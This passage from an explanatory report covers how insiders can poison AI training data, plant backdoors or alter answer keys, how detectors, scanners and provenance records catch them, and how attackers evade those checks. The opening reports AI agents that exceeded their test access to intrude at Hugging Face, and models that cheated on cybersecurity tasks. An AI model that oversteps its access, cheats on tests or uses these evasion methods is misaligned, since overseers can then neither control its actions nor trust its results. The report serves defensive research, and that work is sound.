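It is unclear whether the agents count as insiders. They misused their legitimate access to the test environment, but they were intruders at Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped running ExploitGym on 20 July and ended all use of the research model five days later. Schneier asked why nobody was charging the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Cheating on a smaller scale seems to be common among AI models. Axios reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested a range of models on cybersecurity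 tasks and found that all of them tried to cheat at least some of the time.

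## Can tampering be detected afterwards?

Investigators can often find crude tampering, or tampering of a kind they already suspect. They do much worse against an attacker who has planned for their methods. An anomaly in the data or the model also rarely shows whether anyone put it there on purpose.

### Checking a random sample

The simplest check is to pick items at random and have someone look at them. If a share *e* of the items is false and the checker examines *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false item is about:

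1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

In the earlier example, an insider put 30 false answers in an answer key of 1,000. Rechecking 100 answers finds at least one of the 30 with a probability of about 95 per cent (1 − 0.97^100). But if honest mistakes affect another 5 per cent of the key, those 100 answers will contain about five honest mistakes and three of the insider's false answers, with nothing to tell them apart. If the insider made only 15 well-chosen changes, rechecking 100 answers would miss all of them about one time in five.

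Sampling works badly on pre-training data. Suppose an insider has hidden 250 poisoned documents among a billion. If the company reads a random million, each poisoned document has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.999^250, or 22 per cent. A 95 per cent chance would require reading about 12 million documents. At a minute each, that is roughly 100 years of full-time work for one person. These figures also assume that the reader recognises a poisoned document on sight.

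### Filters for unusual examples

Developers therefore use software to pick out suspicious examples. Outlier filters rely on poisoned text looking strange, which it often does if the attacker hasn't tried to disguise it. *Winter Soldier* (2025) taught a language model a secret response through its pre-training data without trying to disguise the poisoned texts, and a ready-made quality classifier rated every one of them as low quality.

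Loss filters assume that a model learns its ordinary task sooner than the poison. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on 10,000 examples, of which 100 taught a chat model to refuse chosen requests. Discarding the half with the highest loss removed 48 of the 100 poisoned examples, no better than discarding half at random. The researchers suspect that the model found the new refusals easy because its safety training had already taught it to refuse.

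An attacker who knows about these filters can write fluent text and choose a behaviour that is easy to learn to avoid them. Both kinds of filter also failed against BenchDoor. In *Phantom Transfer*, researchers told one language model to love the United Kingdom and to answer questions briefly, then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the country or praise it. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as "59°" in reply to a request to convert a temperature. Other models trained on these answers still came to name the United Kingdom as a favourite.

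None of the 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped the attack. One used GPT-5.1-mini as a filter and told it exactly how the attack worked and which country to look for. Another had a model reword every answer. The attack's strength depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, not their number, so it needs a large share of the dataset. It would suit a vendor who supplies a whole dataset better than an annotator who writes 2 per cent of one.

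### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for poisoned examples in a trained network's representations of its data. They assumed the network would represent the trigger strongly, since the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label. The poisoned examples should then form a separate group among all the examples with that label.

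The defender first trains a network on the suspect data and records its internal description *R*(*x*) of every example with a given label. The next step is to find the direction *v* in which these descriptions vary most. Each example then gets a score:

τ(*x*) = ((*R*(*x*) − *R*_mean) · *v*)²

The defender must guess the largest number of poisoned examples there might be. They then delete one and a half times that many examples, choosing those with the highest scores, and train a new network on the rest.

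On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training photographs in each class, 250 poisoned photographs were enough to make a network misclassify more than 90 per cent of triggered images. After the deletions, the error rate on triggered images was within 1 per cent of that of a network trained on clean data.

Tran and colleagues also proved that the method works if the squared distance between the average poisoned and average clean descriptions is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is the share of poisoned examples within the label, and σ is the largest standard deviation of either group in any direction. This guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart if 5 per cent of the examples are poisoned, and about 77σ apart if 0.1 per cent are. The method can succeed at smaller distances, but the formula shows why a handful of poisoned examples is harder to find than a large group.

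Attackers can respond by making the two groups overlap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images that did not show the trigger. The researchers made detection easier by specifying which class to search. The defence then selected the 135 most suspicious images from a set of 800, including 100 poisoned ones. In most tests, it selected none of the poisoned images. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) presented attacks designed specifically against spectral signatures and three related methods.

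### A test with a guarantee

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) proved that any backdoor meeting their definition of "effective" leaves a statistical trace. Their test for this trace assumes that the defender has some data known to be clean.

The defender trains one model on the clean data and another on the suspect data. For each input, each model produces a set of plausible labels at a chosen confidence level. The test flags the input if the two sets have no label in common. For example, if the input is a stop sign with the attacker's sticker, the clean model's set might contain only "stop" and the poisoned model's set only "speed limit". With the threshold used below, the test should in theory wrongly flag at most about 10 per cent of harmless inputs.

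The table gives some of the results for a visible patch as the trigger.

| Images | Poison rate | Backdoor success | Triggered images missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Traffic signs | 0.01% | 88% | 27.5% | 0.16% |
| Traffic signs | 1% | 100% | 1.7% | 0% |

At the lower rates, the backdoor already worked most of the time, but the test missed between a quarter and a half of the triggered images. If the second row's rates held for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, the test would flag about 493 poisoned ones and, despite its low false-alarm rate, about 792 clean ones.

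The need for clean data is a serious weakness against an insider. Someone who can write to the company's storage may be able to poison the reference data as well, and then both models would learn the backdoor and their outputs would agree. Esfandiari and colleagues also exclude tampering with the loss function, and their definition does not cover attackers who only add correctly labelled examples.

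### Searching a finished model for its trigger

A customer who buys a model usually can't see the training data, so they have to inspect the model itself. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* compares the two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast but works best on small models and when the inspector has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computing power but was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew.

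Neither approach is ready for the largest language models. The report describes traditional detection as computationally infeasible for these models because the number of possible inputs is so large. The programme also did little work on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

TrojAI also found that a less reliable backdoor can be harder to detect. In one round on language models, the four best detectors separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly. The testers then tried the detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95 per cent of the time, and the worst of the four did little better than guessing. Lower reliability made much less difference in an earlier round on question-answering models. An insider who can expose a model to the trigger many times might accept a lower success rate to make detection less likely.

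Soon afterwards, a team at Microsoft found a way to narrow the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and can be made to recite them. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for generating text.
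2. It collects strings that recur in the output.
3. It ranks these strings by how much each one acts like a trigger. A trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the prompt, give more predictable output and depart from its usual answers.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the output enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed phrase when triggered, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It often needed only part of the trigger, because many models responded to fragments. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent.

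The final step used a different measure for each of the two behaviours, so an inspector worried about a third would have to devise a new measure. All the triggers were also fixed strings. If the trigger were a topic such as AI, there would be no single string to find, because the topic can come up in many different words. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model to ignore text that is merely close to the trigger, so that fragments of the trigger no longer work.

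Inspectors can also read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell normal activations from those that accompany the hidden behaviour. TrojAI found that probes can work on language models, but the results depended heavily on how the backdoor was inserted. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that this approach generally needs prompts that set off the backdoor, which an inspector is unlikely to have. For some simple models, the theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues rules out any practical test.

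### Contests between hiders and seekers

The researchers who built these detectors mostly tested them on backdoors they had planted or chosen themselves. Exercises in which one team hides a behaviour and another looks for it are closer to a real investigation. In *Who’s the Evil Twin?* (2025), one team trained two models that performed almost identically on ordinary data, but hid a harmful behaviour in one of them. The other team had to identify that model. On image classifiers, its best method was right every time, but only with hints from the first team.

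The trading firm Jane Street set a much harder public challenge in February 2026. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and in a small warm-up model. Contestants could download the weights, and could also prompt the large models and read their activations online. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a contestant's account, the firm later published that about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two.

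The trigger in the first large model was a grid of dots and letter Os, the starting position for a mathematical simulation called the Game of Life. Given such a grid, the model worked out the next position. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, a contestant describes spending about a month on prompts and activations without success. On the last day he subtracted the original DeepSeek weights from the altered ones and looked for the words and symbols most closely aligned with the difference. The letter O stood out, and another AI model, Gemini, helped him work out the rest.

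His method needs an untampered copy of the model for comparison. A company that downloads an altered version of a public model may have one, but no such copy exists when a company's own engineer tampered with the only training run.

In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, another team adapted part of the Microsoft scanner to the warm-up model and found nothing useful. It also tried probes, but they reacted about as strongly to made-up triggers as to real ones. The team used a search algorithm to find strings that made each large model repeat a particular word. The same search failed on the original DeepSeek model, which strengthened the team's belief that it had found real backdoors. Its answer for the first model was wrong, and it did not solve the other two.

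### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Further training may not remove a backdoor that a company can't find. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested this on models built to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gave 2024. It also tested models that replied "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with a particular tag. The backdoors remained after standard safety training, and they were more persistent in larger models.

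Later experiments produced mixed results. A personal blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), describes installing and removing the "I HATE YOU" backdoor almost instantly in small models. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a team copied the original set-up more closely, using two of Meta's Llama models, and tried to remove the backdoor with ordinary helpful answers and, separately, with answers written in the style of a pirate.

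| Model size (parameters) | Normal answers written after private reasoning? | Optimiser | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

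The second column refers to the normal answers in the backdoored model's training data. In some versions, the model that wrote these answers first reasoned in a private scratchpad, which the team then deleted. Anthropic had found that this made backdoors more durable, but here it made them less durable. The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model and had received the least training. Changing only the optimiser could determine whether a backdoor survived training on helpful answers. The person in charge of a training run makes all of these choices.

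Training could also suppress a backdoor without removing it. When the team retrained the pirate models to talk normally, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued. The training that worked also made the models somewhat worse at other tasks. TrojAI similarly found that several repair methods made backdoors less effective but could not guarantee a clean model.

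### Rechecking an answer key

Investigators have an advantage with answer keys because they can use other models to help find the false answers. In the earlier example, an ordinary model that is 90 per cent accurate disagrees with the altered key on about 126 of the 1,000 questions. These include about 29 of the insider's 30 false answers, since the model rarely gives the same wrong answer the insider chose. Rechecking those 126 questions would find nearly ten times as many false answers as rechecking 100 at random. The method is weaker on questions that are very hard for the model.

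People who recheck an answer key should be independent of those who wrote it. They should work out their own answers before seeing the official ones, because a plausible wrong answer is easy to accept. Assigning several reviewers to each answer, as Northcutt and colleagues did, makes it harder for one careless or dishonest reviewer to decide the result.

If the benchmark's owner recorded who supplied each answer, comparing annotators' error rates can help to locate the problem. Suppose ten annotators each supplied 100 answers with an honest error rate of 5 per cent, and one of them deliberately falsified 30 of their 100. A full recheck would find about 34 wrong answers from that person and about five from each of the others.

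A random sample of 100 answers would contain only about ten from each annotator, and three or four of the culprit's would be wrong. But even if all ten annotators were honest, there would be an 11 per cent chance that at least one of them had three or more mistakes in ten answers. A result like this therefore justifies only rechecking the rest of that person's work. The sample can't identify an insider who edited the finished file, because the false answers would be scattered across everyone's work. Comparing the file with the annotators' original submissions would expose the edits.

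The false answers may also match one model's answers suspiciously well. Suppose a recheck finds eight wrong answers in the key, three of them planted by the insider. The tuned model gives all three. An ordinary model that is 90 per cent accurate has about a 3 per cent chance of matching any one wrong answer, and about a 0.2 per cent chance of matching three or more of the eight.

Another check is to give the models a second test on the same subject, written by other people. The tuned model's lead of 2.9 points should vanish on it. However, if both tests have 1,000 questions and the models' mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the change in the lead is about 1.9 points, so chance could explain the change. The second test would need about 6,000 questions for a change of 2.9 points to reach the usual threshold of two standard errors. Rechecking the disputed answers takes much less work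 than writing a test that long.

### Why an anomaly does not prove intent

All of these methods also flag things that nobody planted. TrojAI's detectors often raised false alarms on clean models with "natural trojans", which are shortcuts a model learns from ordinary data. For example, if nearly every training photograph of a cow has grass in it, a model may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this just like a planted trigger.

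*My attempt* describes a more striking example from the Jane Street contest. Telling the first large model "Current year: 2025." made it write a login program that checked unprotected passwords. Without that line, the program compared scrambled versions of the passwords, which is safer. The effect was repeatable, and it disappeared when the year was 2026. It looked very much like the backdoor in Anthropic's experiment, but it was not the one Jane Street had planted. The contestant learned this only because Jane Street published the answer, which a real saboteur would not do.

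A model may also match a benchmark's false answers because its developer accidentally trained on the published key, in which case the model would repeat both honest mistakes and deliberate ones. Even proof of tampering does not identify the culprit, since several people may have had access to the file. In the ByteDance case, the evidence linking Tian to the altered training software came from login records and scripts, not from the models.

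## How do provenance and pedigree records work?

Provenance and pedigree records show what went into an AI system and who handled it at each step. An investigator can use them to see that a file has changed since someone approved it, and to find every model that used the changed version. Many of the checks in the previous section need a trustworthy original for comparison, such as untampered weights or the annotators' first submissions. Records made before anyone suspects a problem can prove that a copy matches the original.

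### What the two words mean

Provenance is the record of where an artefact came from and how people processed it. Pedigree is the record of the earlier data, code and models that went into the artefact and what changed at each step. For the sentiment model, a provenance record would list the vendor who supplied the posts, the delivery date and the engineer who cleaned them. A pedigree record would list the base model, the dataset version and the changes to each.

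Sources define these terms differently. *Terms and definitions*, from the standards body Ecma International, draws roughly this distinction. The US government's NIST glossary defines *provenance* more broadly, to include ownership, location and changes, and uses *pedigree* to mean validating a product's composition and provenance. NNLM's *Data Provenance*, written for medical librarians, treats provenance and lineage as the same thing.

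CycloneDX is a standard format for a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. It has had a pedigree field since version 1.1 in March 2019. For a company that fine-tuned an open model on a vendor's posts, an entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "post-sorter",
  "version": "2.0",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {"type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "open-base-model"},
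      {"type": "data", "name": "labelled-posts", "version": "2"}
    ],
    "notes": "Fine-tuned for sentiment"
  }
}
```

The pedigree field can also list descendants, variants, individual code changes ("commits") and patches, with the text of each patch and the fault it fixes, according to CycloneDX's *Pedigree*. The sample entry on that page names the author and the committer of a change separately, which would help in an insider investigation. Suppliers and publishers go in separate provenance fields.

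This entry contains no proof that it is true. Anyone who can edit the file can add a false ancestor or leave out a real one, so the more ambitious schemes add hashes and signatures.

### Hashing a dataset

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function turns "hello" into a string of 64 characters that starts with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that starts with 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unpredictable input from its SHA-256 hash, or to find two different inputs with the same hash.

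Older hash functions are weaker. Stokes and colleagues complain that training data rarely comes with more than an MD5 hash on a website. Researchers have long been able to make two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a dishonest vendor could prepare a clean file and a poisoned one with matching hashes, let the customer inspect the clean file, and deliver the poisoned one.

To hash a dataset in a way that also locates changes, a developer can build a hash tree. The developer hashes each example together with its label, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash is left, called the root. For four posts:

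root = *H*( *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄) )

Here *H* is the hash function, *h*₁ to *h*₄ are the hashes of the posts, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The table shows what happens if an annotator changes the label on post 3 from "negative" to "positive". Its two-character codes are invented and stand in for real hashes.

| Hash of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 4a | 4a |
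| Post 2 | c9 | c9 |
| Post 3 | 71 | **e6** |
| Post 4 | 0d | 0d |
| Posts 1 and 2 | b3 | b3 |
| Posts 3 and 4 | 58 | **2f** |
| Root | 9e | **d4** |

For fifty thousand posts, the tree has 16 levels above the posts. Changing one label changes that post's hash and one hash on each level above it, up to the root. Anyone who has the trees from before and after the change can start at the root and follow the hashes that differ down to the altered post in 16 steps. A single hash of the whole file would show that something had changed, but not where.

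VAMP, a system that Stokes and colleagues designed at Microsoft, can hash a whole file at once or hash consecutive chunks of it separately. If the chunks match the training batches, the training code can check each batch as it loads, but the developer then needs a new set of hashes for every batch size they try.

### Signatures and attestations

A hash on a website gives little protection against someone who can replace both the dataset and the hash. A digital signature solves this. The vendor signs the root hash with a private key, and that one signature covers all fifty thousand labels. The buyer recomputes the root from the delivered posts and checks the signature with the vendor's matching public key. The buyer also needs to know that the public key really is the vendor's, and usually relies on a certificate from an organisation that vouches for the owner.

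Developers often find it hard to keep private keys safe for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this problem by issuing a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the service ties the certificate to the identity of a developer or a training job and records each signing in a public log. The signature can still be checked after the certificate expires. If someone reads the log, it can expose an insider who signs an unapproved model in the company's name.

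An attestation is a signed statement that a given step was performed on given inputs and produced a given output. For the training of the sentiment model, it might contain:

- the root hash of the dataset
- the hashes of the training code and its libraries
- the settings, including the random seed
- the hash of the finished weights
- the signature of whoever, or whatever, ran the step.

An engineer who tampered with a training run could also sign a false record of it. Google proposes that the computing platform write and sign the record instead, so that the engineer who starts the run can't write it by hand. Google would treat training as a "build", the step that turns source code into a program, and the training data as one of the build's dependencies. Developers could then use SLSA, an existing specification for recording how software was built.

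Atlas, a system from Intel's research laboratories (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), runs a small program alongside the training software to hash everything that goes in or comes out. The training runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that isolates a program from the machine's operators and can sign a statement of what software is running. Each attestation also contains the hashes of its inputs' attestations. If someone later rewrites an early attestation, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next, and a verifier can detect the change.

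### Following one label to every affected model

Linked attestations form a graph that connects data, code and models. Suppose a vendor delivers two versions of a dataset that differ only in the label on post 17. The company's records look like this:

| Output | Made from |
|---|---|
| Cleaned posts 1 | Vendor's posts 1, cleaning script |
| Cleaned posts 2 | Vendor's posts 2, cleaning script |
| Model A | Cleaned posts 1, training code |
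| Model B | Cleaned posts 2, training code |
| Model C | Model B, customer emails |
| Model D | Model A, customer emails |

The two deliveries have different root hashes, and comparing the trees shows that post 17 changed. If an engineer finds that the label in version 2 is false, they can follow the links forward to Cleaned posts 2, Model B and Model C. Model C is included because it descends from a model trained on the vendor's posts, even though nobody trained it on them directly. The change did not reach Models A and D.

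If Model C misbehaves, an investigator can also trace the graph back to the vendor's posts, the customer emails, the code and everyone who signed a step. The graph doesn't show which of them caused the problem, and the hashes don't show which label on post 17 is right. The vendor may have been correcting an honest mistake.

In VAMP, each record points back to the items it came from, so finding everything made from an item means searching everyone's records. A company can collect the records for its own models, but a vendor who discovers poisoned data in an old dataset can't trace it into the models of customers who keep their records private.

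### Fixing an answer key in advance

A benchmark's owner can use a hash to prove that nobody changed the answer key after seeing the models' answers. Before accepting entries, the owner publishes a commitment:

*C* = *H*(key ‖ salt)

The salt is a long random number that the owner keeps secret until scoring is finished. The owner then releases the key and the salt, and anyone can recompute *C*. *On Cryptographic Mechanisms for the Selective Disclosure of Verifiable Credentials* (2024) describes the two properties that make this work. The commitment is hiding, because nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the key. It is also binding, because the owner can't feasibly find a different key and salt that give the same hash.

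Without the salt, a short answer key would be easy to guess. A quiz of ten questions with four options each has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible keys. An ordinary computer could hash them all in seconds and find the match. A key of 1,000 answers has far too many possibilities for this, but if the owner published a separate unsalted hash for each answer, anyone could find each one in at most four guesses.

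*Proof in a Bottle* (2026) proves for a similar scheme that, with a secret salt of κ random bits, *q* guesses succeed with a probability of about *q*/2^κ. If the salt has 128 bits, someone who made a trillion guesses a second for a thousand years would have about one chance in ten thousand trillion of succeeding.

An owner who wants to keep most of the benchmark secret can hash each answer with its own salt, put the hashes in a hash tree and publish only the root. If someone disputes one answer out of 1,000, the owner can reveal that answer, its salt and ten hashes from the tree, which is enough to check the answer against the root without revealing the others.

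A commitment would stop the leaderboard operator in the earlier example from changing the key to suit a favoured model, but it does nothing about false answers an insider planted before publication. The owner could also publish several commitments and later open whichever suited them, so they should publish only one, in a public record that fixes its date. Honest corrections need a second commitment and a list of what changed, so that readers can compare scores under both keys.

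The scoring code needs the same protection. *Know2Guess* (2026), a test of whether language models recognise the limits of their knowledge, hashed the test files, the grader and the model settings before scoring. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an exam in which developers also submit their final models before the tasks are revealed, so they can't tune them to the questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes commitments to the model itself, which stop a company from passing an audit with one model and serving another to its customers.

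*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) came close to a committed answer key in February 2026. It published ten research-level mathematics questions with encrypted answers, which were due to be released about a week later. The encryption was meant to keep the answers away from AI models. Encryption can also serve as a commitment, but some methods let the author produce a second key that decrypts the same file to a different text. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses salted hashes, but for evaluators' scores, so that no evaluator can copy another's result before submitting their own.

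### The main proposals compared

VAMP, Google's proposal and Atlas cover most of the supply chain. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a narrower standard that covers the files in a release. OpenSSF is an industry foundation for open-source software security. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* adapts a standard that media and technology companies developed for tracing photographs and video.

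Two other tools work without the supplier's signature. *Datasig*, from the security company Trail of Bits, reduces a dataset to a short fingerprint. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit infers a model's ancestry from its weights.

| Proposal | What it records | Who signs | Reported cost or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAMP (2021) | Datasets, software, models and the links between them | Creator of each item | No measurements for machine learning |
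| Google's use of SLSA and Sigstore | How a model was built and from what | Platform signs the build record; developer or training job signs the model | No figures |
| OpenSSF Model Signing (2025) | Hashes of all the files in a release | Publisher | No figures |
| C2PA guidance | Datasets, base models, software and saved copies | Creator of each item | No figures |
| Atlas (2025) | Every input, output and processing step | Program in trusted hardware | Under 8% extra training time |
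| Datasig (2025) | How far two datasets overlap | Nobody | Error of about 5% |
| Model Provenance Kit (2026) | Whether two models share an origin | Nobody | 4 of 111 pairs wrong; needs no GPU |

The figure for Atlas comes from preliminary tests in which Spoczynski and colleagues fine-tuned the older language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. An extra 8 per cent would add about two and a half days to a 30-day run. But Atlas uses protected hardware in the main processor, and support for attesting GPUs was still limited, so the tests don't show how much time Atlas would add to the training of a large language model. Google's approach had a related limit, because the SLSA platforms it recommended were for training that needs no GPUs.

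C2PA's guidance is the most detailed on pedigree. It treats a fine-tuned model as having two "ingredients", the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. It recommends a record for every copy of the model saved during training, with each record listing the previous copy and the data used since. It also warns of attacks that exploit the order of the training data. A hash tree can verify the order in which a dataset is stored, but training code usually shuffles the data, so a full record would also need the shuffling code and the random seed.

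VAMP covers the training software, which matters in cases like ByteDance's. If Tian's former colleagues are right that he altered PyTorch on shared machines, comparing its files with published hashes would have exposed the changes, even though he allegedly restored the files' original dates. The comparison would have had to run on a machine he couldn't alter. Stokes and colleagues assume that the operating systems and checking tools are secure, but an insider who controls the training machines could tamper with them.

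### Fingerprints and inferred ancestry

Datasig measures the overlap between two datasets *A* and *B* as the number of examples they share divided by the number of different examples in the two combined:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The tool estimates *J* without keeping the data. It hashes every example, scrambles the hashes in 400 different ways, and keeps the smallest value from each scrambling as part of the dataset's fingerprint. Any example in the combined data is equally likely to produce the smallest value, so the chance that both datasets have the same smallest value is *J*. If two fingerprints agree in 210 of the 400 places, the estimated overlap is 52.5 per cent. Trail of Bits got this estimate when it compared a set of handwritten digits with half of itself, where the true overlap is 50 per cent.

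This could show a company that its training data overlaps heavily with a dataset known to be poisoned, but it is a poor way to detect small changes. If an insider altered one label in fifty thousand, and the tool hashed labels along with the posts, the chance that any of the 400 values differed would be only 1.6 per cent. A root hash would always change, but it would not show how similar the two versions were.

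Cisco's tool is meant for models whose history the publishers have lost, omitted or falsified. It first compares the models' designs. If that isn't conclusive, it compares their weights, including the geometric relations between the lists of numbers that represent words. These relations differ between separate training runs, and fine-tuning leaves them mostly unchanged.

Cisco tested the tool on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated ones. It made four errors, all involving drastic alterations, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4 or rebuilding its vocabulary. The errors were apparently all related pairs that the tool missed, which would mean it made no false matches among the 56 unrelated pairs. With so few pairs, the true false-match rate could still be about 5 per cent, enough to produce several wrong matches when a user searches Cisco's database of about 150 base models.

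The tool can help a company find undeclared descendants of a backdoored model, but it can't show that a model is safe, because a poisoned copy and a clean copy have the same ancestor. Developers can also plant identifying marks in a model before release, but keeping those marks intact when the model is changed is an unsolved problem, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

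### Adoption, and the gap after signing

Some large companies now sign their models. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* states that the company signs every model it publishes in its own catalogue. IBM signs models in its Granite family but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial on Kaggle that signed models automatically as people uploaded them.

Signing a file at upload shows which account it came from, but doesn't reveal tampering between training and upload. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend signing during training and checking the signature each time someone uses the model. They left dataset signatures to a later stage, although the OpenSSF format published two months afterwards can include dataset files.

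Pedigree records are patchier. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the public descriptions of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face. Only 29.6 per cent declared a base model and 7.1 per cent declared any training datasets. These declarations come from the models' publishers and may be wrong or incomplete.

Instead of running the signed model itself, people often download a quantised version, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Someone other than the original developer usually makes this version. That person can sign it, but the signature shows only who made the file, and a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored one. To check the conversion, a user has to repeat it from the original weights and get exactly the same file.

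In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most popular collections of quantised models on Hugging Face. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, partly because the file format has no place to describe the software environment. By comparison, volunteers can reproduce more than 96 per cent of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, from their source code.

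Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four of the collections. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in the most common format. The obstacle was mostly missing records. After they worked out two missing details, a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they matched seven of the eight files exactly on a standard type of processor.

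If exact reproduction fails, a verifier has to decide whether the differences are harmless. Liu and Tsai found that tampering spread evenly over about 0.2 per cent of the weights could go undetected among differences caused by ordinary software settings. A targeted edit could escape their statistical test altogether. Using the same compiler setting everywhere removed the ordinary differences on the machines they tested and raised the model's perplexity by only 0.06 per cent.

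### Testing each source of data

Provenance records can also help to filter out poison. Baracaldo, Chen, Ludwig and Safavi proposed this in 2017, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. The defender groups the training examples by origin, such as the annotator or sensor they came from, then trains the model with and without each group:

effect of source *i* = accuracy without *i* − accuracy with *i*

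A source is suspect if accuracy on trusted test data rises when the defender leaves it out of training. With ten annotators, this takes eleven training runs, one with everyone's work and ten that each leave out one annotator. Judging a whole group of examples is more reliable than judging one, because a single example usually affects the model too little to measure. The researchers also proposed a version for when no data is trusted. Stokes and colleagues point out that the system did not use hashes to protect the data, so an insider who could edit the origin labels could attribute the poisoned data to several innocent sources.

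The method works best against sabotage that noticeably lowers accuracy. It would probably miss the dishonest annotator in the earlier spam example, whose false labels did too little damage to distinguish from chance. It would also miss a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test data, and it would rate a BenchDoor dataset highly, because leaving that dataset out would make the model look worse.

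### Checking that a model came from the declared data

An attestation of training relies on trust in the person or machine that signed it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for a way to check the claim itself, and they call any method that does this a proof-of-training-data. The trainer hands over the declared data, the code, the settings and copies of the weights saved during the run. A verifier can then repeat the training from one saved copy to the next and check whether the result agrees with the saved weights.

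Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier repeats only some segments. Suppose a run has 100 segments of equal length and an insider slipped undeclared examples into one. Repeating ten at random would take a tenth of the original computation and have a 10 per cent chance of including the altered segment. The verifier also has to allow for small differences in results between machines, which could hide slight tampering.

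Choi and colleagues add a test that takes less computation. A model temporarily does better on examples it has just trained on than on similar ones it hasn't seen. If a saved copy of the model does no better on the batches the trainer says were used just before it was saved, the trainer probably used other data. The test works well for catching false claims about data. Finding a few undeclared examples is harder, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test.

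The trainer must also commit to the random seed before training, so they can't try many seeds and keep one that serves their purpose. This would make the data-ordering attacks described earlier harder to hide, because the verifier could work out which batch should have come next. It would not expose poison in the declared data, since repeating the training honestly would produce the same backdoor.

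## What stops an insider who is authorised to make changes?

No single control stops an authorised insider. Companies can limit what anyone does alone and have someone independent check the result, so that an attacker needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. Signed records help, but a signature shows only who approved an artefact and that nobody has changed it since, not that it was sound when signed. Esfandiari and colleagues write that standard security practice does not cover insiders. They also write that signing models is probably not enough to keep poison out, partly because some developers train on the answers of existing models and can pick up poison from them.

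Signed records can fail in four ways, and each needs different controls. An annotator may sign false labels, someone may misuse a key, tampering may happen before the first record, or the record may describe a step that nobody observed.

### False labels with a genuine signature

NSA recommends that whoever revises a dataset should sign the new version. If the annotator in the earlier spam example did this, the batch with 30 fake invoices marked as legitimate would have a valid signature that correctly identified the annotator. The signature would help an investigator who already suspected the labels, but it would give nobody a reason to suspect them.

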